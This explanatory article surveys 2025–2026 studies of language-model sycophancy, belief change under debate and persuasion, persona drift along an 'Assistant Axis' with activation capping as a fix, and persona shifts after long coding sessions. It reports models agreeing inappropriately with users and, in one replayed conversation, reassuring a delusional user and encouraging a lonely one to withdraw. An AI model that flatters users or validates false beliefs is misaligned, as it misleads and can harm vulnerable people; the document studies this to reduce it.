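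Jain and colleagues also had two models explain political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the thread made no clear difference on average. But when a model could guess a student's politics very accurately, the ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale. Matching a reader's views is less clearly a fault than telling somebody they did nothing wrong, since an explanation may be more useful if it starts from the reader's concerns.

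### A larger test with newer models

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The users were invented, and the researchers designed the 3,298 test messages to push a model toward agreeing, so the study was not a replication. They labelled the claim in each message in advance so that the judge would penalize a model only when it failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging.

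A profile of the user placed directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, 32,000-token conversations containing personal material raised the rate by only 1.7 to 2.6 points, including when the conversations came from a different user. An equally long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points.

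An afternoon of editing is probably more like the technical conversation than the personal ones. The two studies' results differ on whether impersonal text raises or lowers sycophancy, but they used different chats, tasks and models. In both, a thread generally had less effect than a profile, and some models hardly changed.

A small increase in sycophancy could still matter, because users may not recognize it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people became more certain and more extreme in their attitudes after talking to agreeable models. They also trusted these models more and rated them as less biased.

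### Changing a model's mind

Models can also change their answers when nobody is flattering them or asking for agreement. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them a task that filled their context, and then asked again. Some models debated each other from opposite sides, while others faced a model that spent up to ten rounds trying to change their position. Others read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched political subjects online.

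The researchers measured stated beliefs by asking the model to choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. They measured actions by giving the model a task in which each available tool implied a position. For example, a model that says it supports veganism might or might not choose a vegan restaurant. The table shows the share of stated beliefs that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
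|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The debate and persuasion questions were about moral dilemmas and about requests that one model would help with and another would refuse. The reading and research questions were about politics, so the difference between the left and right halves of the table reflects the subject as well as the activity.

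The models' actions also changed, but not always by the same amount as their stated beliefs. After a debate, GPT-5 changed 40.6% of its actions, a smaller share than for its stated beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0% of its actions, a considerably larger share than for its stated beliefs. In persuasion, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Asking a model for its opinion therefore doesn't reliably show whether its behaviour has changed.

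The figures for reading overstate how far the models moved in one direction. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% of its stated beliefs, but its overall position moved only 4.5 percentage points towards the politics of the texts, whether conservative or progressive, so many of the individual changes must have cancelled out. Some answers would probably also change if someone simply asked the same question twice.

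### Good arguments or mere pressure?

A model that is helping someone think through a difficult question should reconsider its position if they point out a consequence it has overlooked. Geng and colleagues' debates can't show whether the models changed position for this kind of reason, because the researchers counted every change the same way and moral dilemmas have no agreed answers.

Persuasion with facts changed 72.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs, while mentioning that high-status people held a view changed 64.4%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, such endorsements worked slightly better than facts, at 42.2% against 37.8%. An expert's endorsement can be evidence, but it should rarely count for as much as the facts themselves. Facts had a clearer advantage with Claude Sonnet 4, at 27.2% against 15.1% for endorsements.

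Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of the reading changed the models' answers. In one test on a few conservative texts, they hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each question, and Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific information. But when they gave Grok only the most relevant sentences, it changed between 77% and 90% of its answers. Either kind of text was evidently enough to change most answers, so the test doesn't show that the model ignored the arguments.

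Factual questions make the distinction easier to test. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is 90% sure of its own, which is odds of 9 to 1. If a source that is right 60% of the time, or 1.5 to 1, supports the other answer, the model's odds should fall to 9 ÷ 1.5, or 6 to 1, and it should keep its answer. If the source is right 95% of the time, or 19 to 1, the odds should fall to 9 to 19, and the model should switch. Switching is correct even if the source is wrong this time, because the model can only use the evidence it has.

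*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that four newer models do weigh sources in roughly this way. The study tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on multiple-choice questions with an added claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source increased. When the user and an apparently reliable source supported different wrong answers, the models sided with the source more often than with the user.

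Telling the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see their answers made little difference. This suggests that they were not agreeing just to please the user. They may instead give too much weight to any claim in their context, though an unsupported claim from the user influenced them more than the same claim from a neutral third party.

The less sycophantic models were also less willing to accept good evidence. On a set of questions where half of the suggested answers were correct, Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of those from a trustworthy source. Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus looks far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it distinguished less between the two sources. Its adoption rate was 6 percentage points higher for the trustworthy source than for the user, compared with 20 points for Sonnet.

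In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off when they trained four small open models. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" It corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when it received a reference note. Training it to resist pressure lowered the rate at which it gave up correct answers by 32.9 points on a fact-checking test, but lowered the rate at which it corrected wrong ones by about 50. Training models both to resist pressure and to correct their errors avoided much of this damage, though not on every test.

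The reference note worked less well for all four models when the user presented it as a personal opinion. A user who has evidence should therefore paste in the source instead of writing "I think".

### The assistant character

A model's character can shift as well as its opinions. Developers train chat models to behave like a helpful assistant, but the same models can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that shows how close it is to its usual assistant character.

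1. With help from another model, they listed 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts for each role, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The researchers kept the replies that fitted the role.
3. They averaged the model's internal vectors over the replies for each role, and did the same for replies in its normal character.
4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the vector for the normal character. The result is the Assistant Axis.

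To track a conversation, they projected the internal vectors for each reply onto this axis, which gives one number per reply. A high number means the model's activity resembles its usual activity as an assistant. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are near that end of the axis, while ghost and hermit are far from it.

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They had no instruction about which character to play, so this drift is not instruction decay.

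The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The drift may therefore come mainly from the user's messages becoming more emotional or philosophical, rather than from the model moving a little further away at every turn. Practical questions and editing requests kept the models near the assistant end. Requests to write in a particular author's voice moved them away, so even an editing session could cause some drift.

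Moving away from the assistant end isn't necessarily harmful. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, and a person in distress may not want a reply that sounds like a consultant. But some of the conversations ended badly. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of AI mind. Qwen was cautious at first, but after the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, it encouraged a lonely user to withdraw from other people.

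### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues reduced this drift with activation capping, which keeps the model's position on the axis from falling below a chosen minimum:

new h = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal vector, v is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is h's position on the axis, and τ (tau) is the minimum position. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. The researchers applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

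When they replayed the troubling conversations with the cap, Qwen responded more cautiously to the user's theory and encouraged the lonely user to stay in touch with others. The replays reused the original user messages, although a real user might have responded differently to the new replies.

A stronger or badly placed intervention can make a model less capable. Anthropic, whose research fellowship supported the work, warns that constantly pushing a model towards the assistant character carries this risk. Capping intervenes only when the model leaves its normal range. With the best settings, it barely changed scores for instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. These tests don't measure creative writing, which might suffer because it often requires a voice unlike the assistant's. Users of commercial chat apps can't apply capping or other forms of steering.

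The three models were well below the frontier and did not use reasoning, and all the users were simulated. The contrast between subjects is convincing for these models, but it may be weaker or stronger in current ones.

### Are long coding sessions an exception?

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions with the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex, which were much longer than the 15-turn conversations. Of these sessions, 48 were about software. At various points, they copied the session, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the original. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

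One question was about the model's favourite programming language. After the filler, a model would typically say that it had no preferences, but after a coding session it might choose Python and explain why. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the cautious assistant manner. In the main session, the scores of 17 of 23 models differed by at least 0.3 points between the two conditions.

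The change appeared early and did not grow as the session continued. Sessions on unrelated work had a similar effect, and compaction did not reliably reverse it. A short reminder that it was an AI assistant without preferences restored the model's usual manner, though this may be because the reminder told it what to say.

The size of the change is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 differed by an average of only 0.165 points according to the main judge. When Ding and colleagues used five different judges, the judges disagreed about the direction of the average change. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

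Lu and colleagues measured internal activity while the model was helping with code, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about the model itself, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A model can remain a competent assistant while it works and still answer a personal question more freely afterwards. Naming a favourite language is also harmless, and some users would prefer it to a disclaimer.

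### Tone without agreement

A supportive tone is hard to separate from agreement, partly because training for the first can also reward the second. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring guides for desirable qualities. Its guide for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and its guide for social harmony favoured not correcting users even when they were wrong. When the researchers trained a small Llama model with a guide for each of 20 such qualities, it agreed inappropriately more often than when trained with a guide for the opposite quality. The average difference was only 3 points, and the researchers had chosen qualities likely to produce it.

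The way a user states a view matters more. In the main test, the models agreed inappropriately in 34% of replies when the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it. The user with the report may therefore get a more honest answer by writing, "I think it was the holidays, but I may be wrong."

A stricter check is to change the user's hopes while keeping the evidence the same. The user could open two new chats with the same survey figures, writing in one that they hope the holidays caused the drop in responses and in the other that they hope the questionnaire did. The replies may differ in wording and tone, but they should reach the same conclusion. If the user then adds that responses fell just as much in regions where schools were still open, the next reply in each chat should treat the holidays as a less likely cause.
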